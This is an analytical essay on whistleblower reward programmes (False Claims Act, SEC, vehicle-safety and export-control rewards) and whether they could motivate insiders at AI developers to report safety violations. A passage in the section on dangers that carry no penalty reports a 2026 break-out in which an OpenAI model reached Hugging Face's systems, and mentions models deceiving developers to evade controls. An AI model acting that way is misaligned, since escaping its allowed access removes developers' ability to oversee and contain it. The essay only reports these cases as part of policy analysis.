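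Critics of the Act infer that most of the suits the Justice Department declined to join had no merit. Supporters reply that the government wins because it can threaten to bar a company from all future federal business, which a relator can't do. Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, examined about 4,000 suits and found some support for both views. The department's choices mostly reflected the merits of the case and showed little sign of party politics. But they also depended on its limited resources and on the defendant, including how powerful the company was. So a relator with good evidence can still have to pursue the case without the government.

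An AI programme that copied these rules would be slow. The seal gives investigators time to work without the company knowing, which makes sense for recovering money already lost but much less sense when a developer plans to release a dangerous model next month.

### Record recoveries and smaller rewards

In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, False Claims Act cases led to more than $6.8 billion of settlements and judgments, a record for the Act. According to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits that year, up from the previous year's record of 980. Qui tam suits, including some from earlier years, accounted for over $5.3 billion of the total. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the same total.

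Relators nevertheless received 31% less than the year before. The table uses the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*, which begin in October 1986.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | All years since 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qui tam suits filed | 980 | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| Settlements and judgments, government joined | $2.32 billion | $3.05 billion | $53.11 billion |
| Settlements and judgments, government declined | $0.31 billion | $2.29 billion | $7.86 billion |
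| Rewards to relators | $479 million | $330 million | $9.96 billion |
| Rewards as a share of qui tam settlements and judgments | 18% | 6% | 16% |

The 6% share is well below the legal minimum of 15%, and the National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026) calls it curious. The share is probably low mainly because the government has not collected much of the money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* points out that the total includes large judgments that companies are appealing, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen. The government pays whistleblowers only from what it collects, and only on the part of a settlement that their own claims produced. Paul Hastings' *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025* notes that the government had also not yet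 settled the whistleblower's share in some cases.

The department's figures support this explanation. Up to 2024, relators had received about 24% of the money from suits that the government declined. In 2025 they received 2%, so most of the missing rewards are in suits that relators ran themselves. The Janssen suit was one of these, so its relators are entitled to at least 25% of any recovery. They will receive at least $400 million if the verdict survives, but nothing from it otherwise.

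Recoveries are also small compared with what the government spends. Mendoza, in *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, puts qui tam recoveries at 0.076% of federal spending that year, including money under appeal. Leder-Luis cites an official estimate that Medicare's main programme made $48 billion of improper payments in 2017, though many of those were honest payments with missing paperwork. To make much difference to fraud, the Act would have to work mainly by deterring it.

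### How much fraud the suits deterred

Leder-Luis tried to measure that deterrence for Medicare. The study groups some of the largest successful suits, which involved hundreds of defendants, into four case studies by type of alleged fraud.

For each case, Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent on the suspect treatment if nobody had sued. The method, synthetic control, combines treatments unaffected by any suit into an artificial comparison whose spending followed the same path before the suit. Fraudulent billing tends to rise unusually fast, so few treatments match it in the same years. Leder-Luis therefore also used treatments whose spending had risen in the same way at other times, and shifted them to line up. The estimated saving is the gap between the comparison's spending and what Medicare actually spent on the suspect treatment, minus any extra spending on substitute treatments.

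Over the first five years after the suits began, the savings came to $18.9 billion, while the settlements totalled $1.9 billion. The ratio of savings to settlement varied widely across the four case studies and averaged 6.8. By comparison, federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblower suits in 2018. Leder-Luis also checked whether suits over one spinal operation had harmed patients by discouraging doctors from performing it, and found no evidence that they had.

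If the whistleblowers in these cases received 15 to 25% of the settlements, their rewards totalled $285 million to $475 million, and Medicare saved at least $40 for every dollar of reward. That is an excellent return, but it is little help in deciding how large rewards should be, because the same people might have sued for half as much. Leder-Luis studies the existing system and does not estimate what would have happened without rewards.

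The four case studies also cover only about 7% of the money from health-care settlements, and they come from the most successful end of the range, so multiplying all whistleblower settlements by ten would not give a reliable estimate of total savings. Spending on some of these treatments might have fallen anyway, for instance because doctors had come to doubt that they worked, although the results held up under several checks. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out savings from companies that gave up a different fraud for fear of being caught next.

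Leder-Luis also points out that whistleblowers' rewards don't match the value of their reports. Suppose a fraud costs Medicare $1 million a month. A whistleblower who stops it after two months can claim a share of $6 million in treble damages, while one who stops it after five years can claim a share of $180 million. At a 20% reward share, the first receives $1.2 million and the second $36 million, although the first report prevented far more fraud. Leder-Luis suggests that the government could instead pay whistleblowers a share of the savings that follow their reports. A safety regulator would have even more reason to want early reports, ideally before a dangerous model does any damage.

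### Whether larger rewards bring more reports

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer to testing the effect of reward size. A federal appeals court's rulings bind only the trial courts in its own region. On three occasions, an appeals court made qui tam suits more lucrative in its region, by giving whistleblowers more power in settlement talks or by increasing the damages or penalties available. The judges ruled for legal reasons and were assigned to cases by chance, so the rulings worked rather like an experiment. Dey and colleagues compared the affected regions with the others before and after each ruling, using more than 5,000 suits from 1994 to 2012.

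In the affected regions, relators filed 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department also investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer, which Dey and colleagues interpret as a sign that relators were bringing better information, though the cases could also have been more confusing. The share of suits that the government joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%, which would be surprising if the extra money had mainly attracted bad cases. Relators did not become less likely to complain inside the company before they sued.

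This is good evidence that people respond to the size of the reward. But a government can't use it to estimate how many extra reports it would get by offering another $1 million, because the three rulings changed different things. All of these relators could already expect at least 15% of any recovery, so the study can't show what would happen in an industry where whistleblowers currently get no reward. It also leaves out complaints that companies resolved before anyone sued, which may be the most useful ones when the problem is a safety lapse.

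More than a third of the whistleblowers Dey and colleagues studied said in their court filings that the company had fired them, and about 16% described harassment. Only 21% reported no retaliation. Companies mostly ignored the original complaint and opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases.

The long-run damage was milder than these figures suggest. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job in about a year, and 52% moved to one that was at least as good. Dey and colleagues also matched up to 1,168 whistleblowers with colleagues of the same gender and similar age in similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower than those of their matched colleagues, a loss of up to $6,500 a year, but they were no more likely to go bankrupt.

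The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for 21 years.

The comparison is rough. Dey and colleagues used the median income of each person's neighbourhood in place of their salary, so a manager who lost half her pay but kept her house would appear to have lost nothing. The $140,000 is an average, and most relators win nothing. The average is also sensitive to a handful of huge rewards. Dividing the total in Leder-Luis's data by the number of health-care suits, including the failed ones, gives about $1.3 million per suit.

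The study included only people who had decided to report. Those who expected to lose the most probably kept quiet, so the average loss among whistleblowers is likely to be lower than the loss that stops others from reporting. The whistleblowers who lost income were mainly rank-and-file employees, who earned far less than frontier AI developers pay.

### The SEC's programme

Whistleblowers file a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, but they only have to send a tip to the SEC, which decides whether to pursue it. The SEC pays rewards of 10 to 30% of what it collects, using a fund of past penalties. The fund held $318.5 million in September 2025.

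The SEC has more freedom to choose the percentage than a court does under the False Claims Act. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the significance of the information is a critical factor. Whistleblowers can also receive more if they help investigators understand complicated transactions, or if they first used the company's own reporting system. They can receive less if they took part in the wrongdoing or waited unreasonably long to report it. The reward is therefore a share of the penalty, but the size of that share depends partly on the value of the information. When 30% would probably come to $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30% to anyone who did nothing wrong.

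The SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and about $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. The average reward fell from about $5.4 million to $1.25 million. A single $98 million reward in fiscal 2024, shared by two people, accounts for about half of the drop in the total. Even without it, the total fell by more than 60%.

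One bad year is weak evidence that the programme is failing, because a few huge cases make the totals vary widely from year to year. Cash payments were higher than new awards, at $170 million, because the SEC was still paying out earlier ones. But the agency's priorities have changed. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the SEC's chairman boasts of having "put a stop to regulation by enforcement", and that Democratic senators have questioned him about cases the agency dropped. Rewards often arrive years after the tip, so if the SEC now brings fewer cases, the effect on whistleblowers could last for some time.

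People have not stopped sending tips. The SEC received about 27,000 from whistleblowers in fiscal 2025, up from 24,980 the year before, a figure given by the law firm Phillips & Cohen. These totals understate the growth in tips from everyone else, because the same two people sent more than 14,000 in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without them, the number rose from under 11,000 to about 15,000. Advocates quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warn that people will be less willing to speak up if the agency keeps denying rewards. They may be right, and the 2025 increase is not evidence against them, because the public learned of the fall in rewards only in February 2026, after that year's tips had come in.

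A whistleblower's chance of a reward is low. The SEC rewarded 48 people in a year when it received about 15,000 tips, excluding those from its two most prolific tipsters. The rewards and tips involve different cases, but the comparison suggests that fewer than one tip in a hundred earns a reward. Another 275 people applied unsuccessfully, often because investigators had never used their information. In one case, the SEC credited a whistleblower with explaining complicated transactions and identifying key witnesses, but paid nothing because it had not collected any of the penalty.

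The SEC's experience also gives some idea of the staff an AI programme would need. Two people can send thousands of tips with almost no effort, and someone has to sort through them. The False Claims Act partly avoids this, because a relator has to find a lawyer who thinks the case is worth pursuing. But an employee who saw one alarming test result can send the SEC a tip that evening, while a lawsuit takes far longer to prepare.

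### Proposals to cap rewards

In 2010 a former employee of a drug company received $96 million under the False Claims Act and said she had acted out of concern for patients. Hutt and Dolinsky ask why the government should pay someone that much if she was not doing it for the money, and propose a limit of $15 million per reward. In 2009 Senator Jon Kyl had offered Congress a choice of limits between $5 million and $50 million. None passed, although Senator Chuck Grassley, who now sponsors the AI whistleblower bill, agreed that the idea deserved discussion.

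Hutt and Dolinsky get to $15 million by asking how much a whistleblower would need to never work again. The best-paid group they consider, hospital doctors, earned $228,343 a year including benefits, so replacing 25 years of pay would take $5.7 million. Whistleblowers typically give 40% of the reward to their lawyers, and Hutt and Dolinsky assume they lose 40% of the rest in tax, so a $15 million reward leaves them with $5.4 million.

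They calculate that the cap would have saved at least $674 million in the ten largest cases and made no difference in more than 96% of cases. They also cite interviews with 26 relators in drug company cases, none of whom said money had motivated them. Some of the biggest rewards go to people who never risked a job. A small pharmacy in Florida, Ven-A-Care, collected about $380 million by suing drug manufacturers, apparently with no harm to its business.

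The best argument against a cap is that rare, very large rewards may be needed to attract senior, well-paid insiders. Consider an executive who expects to lose $6 million after tax by reporting and has a one in three chance of success. To break even on average, she needs a reward of $18 million after legal fees and tax, or $50 million before them. A 20% share of a $250 million recovery would be enough. With a $15 million cap, she would expect to lose money by reporting, however large the fraud.

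Hutt and Dolinsky assume that the whistleblower is sure to win. If the chance of winning is 35.7%, as in Leder-Luis's health-care suits, a capped reward has an expected value of at most about $1.9 million after fees and tax, or eight years of the doctor's pay. They also assume that the whistleblower never works again, which is too pessimistic for most people if Dey and colleagues are right about how quickly whistleblowers find new jobs. These two mistakes partly cancel out for an ordinary employee, but not for an executive with a lot of unvested stock.

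The interviews don't settle the question either. People who have just received several million dollars have an obvious reason to say they didn't do it for the money, as Hutt and Dolinsky more or less admit. More importantly, the interviewers spoke only to people who had come forward. The harm from a cap would come from deterring other people from reporting, and nobody has a list of those people to interview.

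A cap could also cost the government more than it saves. Leder-Luis mentions a 2012 whistleblower settlement with the drug company GlaxoSmithKline worth $1.5 billion. If a cap had discouraged the whistleblowers in one case of that size, the government would have lost more than the $674 million that Hutt and Dolinsky hoped to save over 25 years.

This evidence does not show that rewards should be unlimited. The models in the previous section imply that a government wastes money by raising a reward that is already large enough to persuade nearly everyone who knows about the violation. But that amount depends on what the best-placed witnesses stand to lose, so a limit based on hospital doctors' salaries in 2010 would be a poor guide for another industry. Outside the smaller cases that normally earn 30%, however, the SEC's rules forbid the agency to reduce the percentage on the grounds that the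 reward would be large.

### Two court rulings in 2026

Qui tam suits have also faced a constitutional challenge. In 2019 a relator sued her employer and related companies for Medicare fraud (*Zafirov*). A federal judge in Florida threw the suit out in 2024, reasoning that relators wield the government's power to enforce the law, so the president or another authorised official must appoint them as officers. If other courts had followed this reasoning, nobody could have brought a qui tam suit.

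On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, unanimously upheld the constitutionality of the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court did not regard relators as officers because they hold no continuing position. Their role ends with the case, they receive at most one payment, and nobody can take over their role.

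The ruling settled only that question. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that the lower court must now decide whether qui tam suits violate two other parts of the Constitution, which give the president executive power and the duty to see that the laws are carried out. Every appeals court that has considered the Act so far has upheld it. But three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in the question, and one of them, Clarence Thomas, has written of "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits. Janssen has also used these arguments in its appeal against the $1.6 billion verdict.

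The doubts are about private people suing in the government's name, so they would not affect a programme like the SEC's, in which the agency brings the case and then pays for the tip. Anyone designing rewards for AI reports would be safer with the SEC's model, at least until the Supreme Court rules. Under that model, however, a whistleblower cannot pursue the case if the agency declines to.

The second ruling shows that the government can also stop a relator who is suing on its behalf. In September 2020 Ventavia, a company that ran three of the sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired Brook Jackson as a regional director. Within two weeks she was worried that staff were not following the trial's rules. She complained to her supervisors and recommended that they pause enrolment until they had fixed the problems. She then contacted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Ventavia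 fired her the same day.

Jackson filed a qui tam suit in January 2021 against Ventavia, Pfizer and the firm that managed the trials. She later alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data, and that the government would not otherwise have authorised the vaccine or paid for it. The government first declined to join the suit, but when she continued alone, it stepped in to end it. It argued that her claims were baseless and conflicted with public health policy, and that the case would burden its agencies with demands for documents. On 13 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, ruled that the government was entitled to do this, with Willett writing in the opinion that the claims "remain the Government's to control".

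The court did not find that the trial data were false, and the government may well have been right about the merits. Reiss (2026), in *Brook Jackson COVID vaccine trial fraud claim dismissal upheld*, emphasises that breaking the rules of a trial is not the same as defrauding the government. But the case is an awkward precedent for using the False Claims Act to reward reports about AI safety testing. A developer might run a required test badly and still give the government the model it paid for. A government that depended on the model could also have its own reasons for wanting the suit dismissed.

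Jackson also lost her retaliation claim. The Act protects employees who try to stop fraud on the government, but the court found that her complaints at work were about how Ventavia ran the trial, and that she had not shown the company knew of any concern about fraud. An engineer who told her manager that a safety test was sloppy, without mentioning the government's money, would probably lose for the same reason.

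## Would a share of the penalty be enough to move an AI insider?

The American reward programmes mostly deal with large frauds, and many of the people they pay earned ordinary salaries. Engineers at frontier developers earn far more, and the penalties in American AI safety laws are tiny compared with those for fraud. A share of the penalty that is generous in a Medicare fraud case could therefore be much less than an AI insider loses by reporting.

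### What an AI insider would lose

Engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity, according to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite. Suppose one of them reports a violation, loses her job and spends a year out of work, about as long as relators typically took to find a new job. If another AI company then hires her at 8% less, roughly the income loss among relators, she is about $735,000 worse off after five years. If no AI company will hire her and she takes a $250,000 job in another industry, she is about $1.8 million worse off over the same period.

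The larger figure may be more realistic. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) describes the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, so if an engineer reports one developer, the others may hear about it.

Equity can increase the loss, because companies usually hand over shares in instalments. Suppose a developer grants an engineer $1.1 million of shares over four years, and their price triples. If she loses her job halfway through, she forfeits shares worth about $1.65 million. The nearly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI was in vested shares, which he had already earned.

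Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its employees can see what their shares are worth and can sell vested shares once any restrictions end. This makes it harder for the company to use vested shares as a threat. But an employee who holds $5 million of stock loses $500,000 if her report lowers the share price by 10%, and selling before she reports could be insider trading.

A few researchers could lose far more. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. No plausible reward would make up for losing an offer like that, but a reward doesn't have to persuade everyone. If forty people know about a skipped test and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 87%. If only two people know, it is just under 10%. So the size of the reward matters most for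 secrets known to a few senior people, who also have the most to lose.

Some of the harm to whistleblowers has little to do with pay. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the drug industry, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Retaliation can also be very hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

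### How large the penalty would have to be

Take a loss of $2 million, about what Kokotajlo risked, and suppose that an insider who reports has a 25% chance of receiving a reward. She needs a reward of $8 million to break even on average. With a 30% reward share, the penalty has to be about $27 million. With a 10% share, it has to be $80 million. In general,

*penalty needed* = *loss* / (*chance of payment* × *reward share*)

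The 25% is only an illustration, since no AI reward programme exists to take a real figure from. About 36% of health-care qui tam suits recover money, whereas fewer than one in a hundred tips to the SEC seem to earn a reward. An engineer with copies of internal test results would presumably have a much better chance than the average SEC tipster. If her chance were 10%, the penalty would have to be $67 million.

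Legal fees also raise the figure. If her lawyers take 40% of the reward, as is typical under the False Claims Act, the $27 million becomes $44 million. She may also have to wait years for the money, and most people would rather keep $2 million than gamble it on a one in four chance of $8 million.

On the other hand, she might not lose anything. If the chance of retaliation is 60%, her expected loss falls to $1.2 million and the penalty only has to be $16 million. And someone who feels strongly about the danger may report it even at a loss.

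### What the AI laws could pay

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident, or breaking its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the money.

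New York's RAISE Act covers the same kinds of violation. The amended text on the New York State Senate's website caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law with the same maximums in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

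The European Union allows much larger fines. *Article 101* of its AI Act, which covers fines for general-purpose models, lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently, including by giving misleading information in response to a Commission request.

The table shows what a share of each maximum penalty would come to if these laws paid rewards.

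| | Maximum penalty | 10% share | 30% share | Average value of the 30% share, with a 25% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 | $225,000 |
| EU AI Act, company with €5 billion turnover | €150 million | €15 million | €45 million | €11.25 million |

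A 30% share of California's maximum penalty would be worth $75,000 on average, which is seven weeks' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Even the optimistic estimate of her losses, $735,000, is almost ten times as much. If California copied the SEC's rules, she would get nothing for reporting a single violation, because the SEC pays only when the sanctions exceed $1 million.

A developer could commit several violations at once, for example by skipping a test its framework requires and then publishing a false statement that it ran the test. But it would take 27 violations, each with the maximum penalty, to reach the $27 million needed to cover a $2 million loss.

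The state penalties used to be larger. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. With a 25% chance of payment, 30% of the old $10 million maximum would have been worth $750,000 on average, enough to cover the optimistic estimate of the engineer's losses. On the same assumptions, only New York's old $30 million maximum for repeat violations would have covered a $2 million loss.

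Low penalties also do little to deter the company. A developer with revenue of $5 billion a year earns $1 million in less than two hours.

In Europe, a maximum fine on any company with a turnover above roughly €900 million would be large enough for a 30% share to cover a $2 million loss. The Commission has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, however, so most fines could be well below the maximum. If it fined a company with €5 billion in turnover a tenth of the maximum, a 30% share would be €4.5 million, which is too little at a 25% chance of payment. (A maximum of 7% applies to banned uses of AI, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* sets out, but skipped safety tests would not normally fall under it.)

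American penalties may yet rise. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, included a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order to restrict a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer that secretly ran a model in breach of such an order for three days could owe $30 million. That would be enough to fund an adequate reward for an insider, but the penalty would apply only after the government had identified the danger and issued an order.

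### Whether a larger share would help

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers more than the usual 10 to 30% of the penalty. They rely partly on Givati's finding that the best reward is larger when whistleblowers lose more by reporting and when the company gains more from breaking the law. They expect both the losses and the gains to be especially large in AI. They add that a larger share may be unnecessary if the penalties are high enough.

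I think that qualification matters more than the recommendation. If an insider stands to lose $2 million and has a 25% chance of being paid, the reward must be at least $8 million to make up for the loss. A penalty below $8 million is too small even if the insider would receive all of it, and from about $27 million the usual 30% share is enough. A larger share helps only for penalties between those two figures. For example, a $16 million penalty would require a 50% share. SB 53's maximum penalty is far too low for any share to be enough, while the EU's maximum for a large developer is high enough for a 30% share to work.

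Beri and Baker also recommend that penalties be high enough to cancel out the gain from breaking the law. But they worry that introducing very high penalties and rewards all at once would make AI companies resist other regulation, such as audits. They suggest that a gradual approach might work better. They would also consider smaller rewards for auditors, who already have good reasons to look for violations.

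### What motivated 30 whistleblowers

Reporting is rarely a purely financial decision, though the break-even sum treats it as one. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from lists of notable cases on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, and a fifth were about safety violations. Beri and Baker used interviews and press reports to record 58 details of each case, including the whistleblower's apparent motives and what happened afterwards.

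At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Employers retaliated against 57 to 67% of them, reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57%, and four people received death threats. The lower figure in each range counts only known cases, while the higher one also counts every unclear case.

Some 27% had a financial motive, but that includes people who hoped to gain from their own employer rather than from a reward, such as an auditor who could expect to be paid more for uncovering fraud. Only five of the 30 hoped for money from outside, and only four used a legal process that could have paid them. Money might have been the sole motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

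Like the studies of relators, this one covers only people who came forward, so it provides little evidence about how many more would report if governments paid them. Beri and Baker tried to reduce this problem by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent, but they found too little information to publish separately. The sample is also small and consists of famous cases, which journalists may prefer to tell as stories about conscience. Beri and Baker tried to correct for flattering accounts by comparing several sources on each case.

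The study also recorded what had discouraged these people before they reported. Fear of retaliation was a factor for 43 to 83%, social pressure for 47 to 77%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report for 40 to 83%. This doubt is a particular problem for rewards based on penalties, because an agency that ignores a report collects no penalty to share.

### When a small reward is worse than none

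If most whistleblowers act partly out of conscience, a reward could backfire by making the decision feel like a financial one. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel's survey experiments, published in 2010, suggest that small rewards are most likely to do this. Without a reward, an engineer might ask whether she could live with keeping quiet. If the state offers her $100,000, she might compare it with her salary and decide that reporting isn't worth it. She might also worry that her colleagues will think she did it for the money.

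The evidence is mixed. Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, cited by Beri and Baker, found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but that results conflict on whether rewards displace moral motives. Whistleblowers filed more suits under the False Claims Act when the potential rewards rose, so any such displacement did not outweigh the appeal of the money. But those rewards were far larger than any that SB 53's penalties could fund, and an experiment cannot easily reproduce the decision to risk a $557,000 job.

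Suppose 100 insiders know about violations and ten would report them out of conscience. A reward worth $75,000 on average might attract three more, who have little to lose. If it also put off four of the original ten, reports would fall from ten to nine. A reward worth $2 million might put off the same four but attract forty others.

Under SB 53 as it stands, a reward of 10 to 30% of the penalty would be too small to protect most insiders from serious loss, but it might be large enough to change how they and their colleagues see the decision to report. That is a good reason not to add one. Unless California raises its penalties, it would probably do better to spend the money on legal help for whistleblowers and on staff to investigate their reports.

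### Safety laws with larger penalties

Penalties for safety violations can fund large rewards. In 2015 Congress created a programme to reward people who work for carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers for reporting serious safety defects or violations. They can receive 10 to 30% of the penalties the government collects if those penalties exceed $1 million.

The programme paid its first reward, of over $24 million, in 2021. It went to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported in 2016 that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were mishandling engine defects. The regulator found that the two companies had been too slow to recall more than 1.6 million vehicles and had given it inaccurate information. They paid $81 million in cash penalties, and Kim received the maximum 30%. A 25% chance of a reward that size would cover a loss of about $6 million, three times what Kokotajlo risked.

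This worked for two reasons that do not apply to AI in the United States. First, Congress had set the maximum penalty for a related series of violations at $105 million, to rise with inflation. That is more than 100 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. Second, a carmaker that learns of a safety defect must tell the regulator within five working days and recall the vehicles. Hiding a defect is therefore a violation even if the car met every technical standard when it left the factory.

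Kim's case shows that a reward based on penalties can pay a well-placed engineer enough, as long as the law requires companies to disclose dangers and heavily punishes those that hide them. But one large reward doesn't prove that the programme makes cars safer. Kim reported the problem before anyone had received a reward, and he waited five years for the money.

A proposed reward for reporting AI chip smuggling could also be large. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have been evading the controls. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines for violations they report. Congress does not appear to have passed it. Beri and Baker also suggest a whistleblower programme for export controls, and would offer foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States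 gives to people who help its investigators.

The civil penalty for breaking export controls can be twice the value of the transaction, so it grows with the size of the offence. A company that smuggled $50 million of chips could owe $100 million, and a 30% share would be $30 million. Many people who see the shipments probably earn much less than AI engineers, so a smaller reward might be enough to persuade them to report. The main difficulty would be collecting the penalty. If the smuggler is a foreign shell company with no American assets, the whistleblower's share could be worth nothing.

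### Fines of up to 1% of revenue

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, and a partner organisation have proposed amendments to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would fine organisations up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation, and individuals up to $10,000. Gitau and colleagues, who wrote the amendments, consider state penalties far too small to deter rich AI companies.

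Because the fine would apply only to retaliation, it could be far larger than the penalty for the safety violation. If a Californian developer with $5 billion in revenue skipped a required safety test and then fired the engineer who reported it, the developer could owe up to $50 million for the firing but only $1 million for skipping the test.

The proposal could still help whistleblowers by deterring companies from punishing them. Ganz and Koch would ideally give the money from such fines to the person who suffered the retaliation. That would work rather like insurance. An engineer who could prove she lost her job in retaliation might receive a huge payment, but one who kept her job and could never get another in the industry would receive nothing. To fund an adequate reward for the report itself, a legislature would have to apply the same percentage to serious safety violations, as the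 EU already does with its 3% maximum.

### Dangers that carry no penalty

Even if penalties were higher, an insider would get no reward for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for a right to warn the public about risks that were not yet illegal.

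SB 53 has since closed part of this gap. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must now publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results. If it finds that a model can give expert help with a bioweapon and leaves this out of the summary, it has probably broken the law. An employee could then report the omission as a violation.

But a developer can weaken its own safety framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it then discloses a worrying result and releases the model anyway, it may well have complied with every requirement. SB 53 also sets no penalty for frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, although some of its rules apply to them.

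SB 53 can also miss incidents that hurt nobody. It probably did not require OpenAI to report the 2026 break-out in which OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face's systems, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but this does not cover deception during tests designed to provoke it.

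An engineer whose warning had prevented the break-out would have earned nothing either, since there would have been no violation to penalise.

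## Can a reward be set by the harm it averts?

Suppose an engineer discovers that a new model will help people attack power grids. She tells a regulator before the release, and the developer adds a safeguard. At another company, an engineer reports the same problem only after attackers have used the model to do $500 million of damage, and the regulator fines the company $50 million. If the reward is 30% of the penalty, the second engineer receives $15 million and the first receives nothing.

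Basing the reward on harm averted would fix this. The harm a report averts is the fall in the probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss:

*harm averted* = (*probability without the report* − *probability with it*) × *loss*

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and a report leads the developer to cut that chance to 0.5%. The report averts $50 million of expected harm. A reward of 10% of that amount would be $5 million, even though nobody broke a law or was hurt. In expectation, that would cover the $2 million Daniel Kokotajlo risked if the chance of payment was at least 40%.

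The reward depends heavily on the starting probability. If the model had only a 0.01% chance of causing the loss, halving it would avert $500,000 in expected losses and the reward would be $50,000, less than five weeks' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. The engineer's evidence, the risk she took and the developer's response could be the same in both cases.

### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

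If the report works, no disaster happens, but there was a 99% chance of that even without the report. A regulator could not be sure that reports reduce the risk even after many similar cases. If it watched 100 models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, it would see no disasters 37% of the time. If reports had halved every one of those risks, it would see none 61% of the time. Leder-Luis could estimate how much whistleblowers saved Medicare because Medicare pays for the same treatments many thousands of times, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

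Testing can help estimate the harm a report averts. Investigators might find that a model helped with an attack on a power grid in 30% of their attempts before the fix and 1% afterwards. They would still have to guess how many people would try such an attack, and how often it would succeed only because of the model's help.

Experts' guesses about such probabilities differ widely. If one expert puts the starting probability at 1% and another at 0.01%, the agency could use the ordinary average, about 0.5%, which gives a reward of about $2.5 million. It could also use the geometric average, 0.1%, which is a tenth of the higher guess and ten times the lower one. The reward would then be $500,000. Both methods are respectable, but the first gives a reward five times as large.

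### Who gets the credit, and who pays

A report averts harm only if someone acts on it. If the developer ignores a correct warning, the engineer earns nothing despite being right. If the developer does act, it can claim it would have found the problem anyway. Suppose a test already on the schedule had a 60% chance of leading to the same fix. Only 40% of the $50 million can then be credited to the report, and the reward falls from $5 million to $2 million. The developer would have most of the evidence about what its test would have found.

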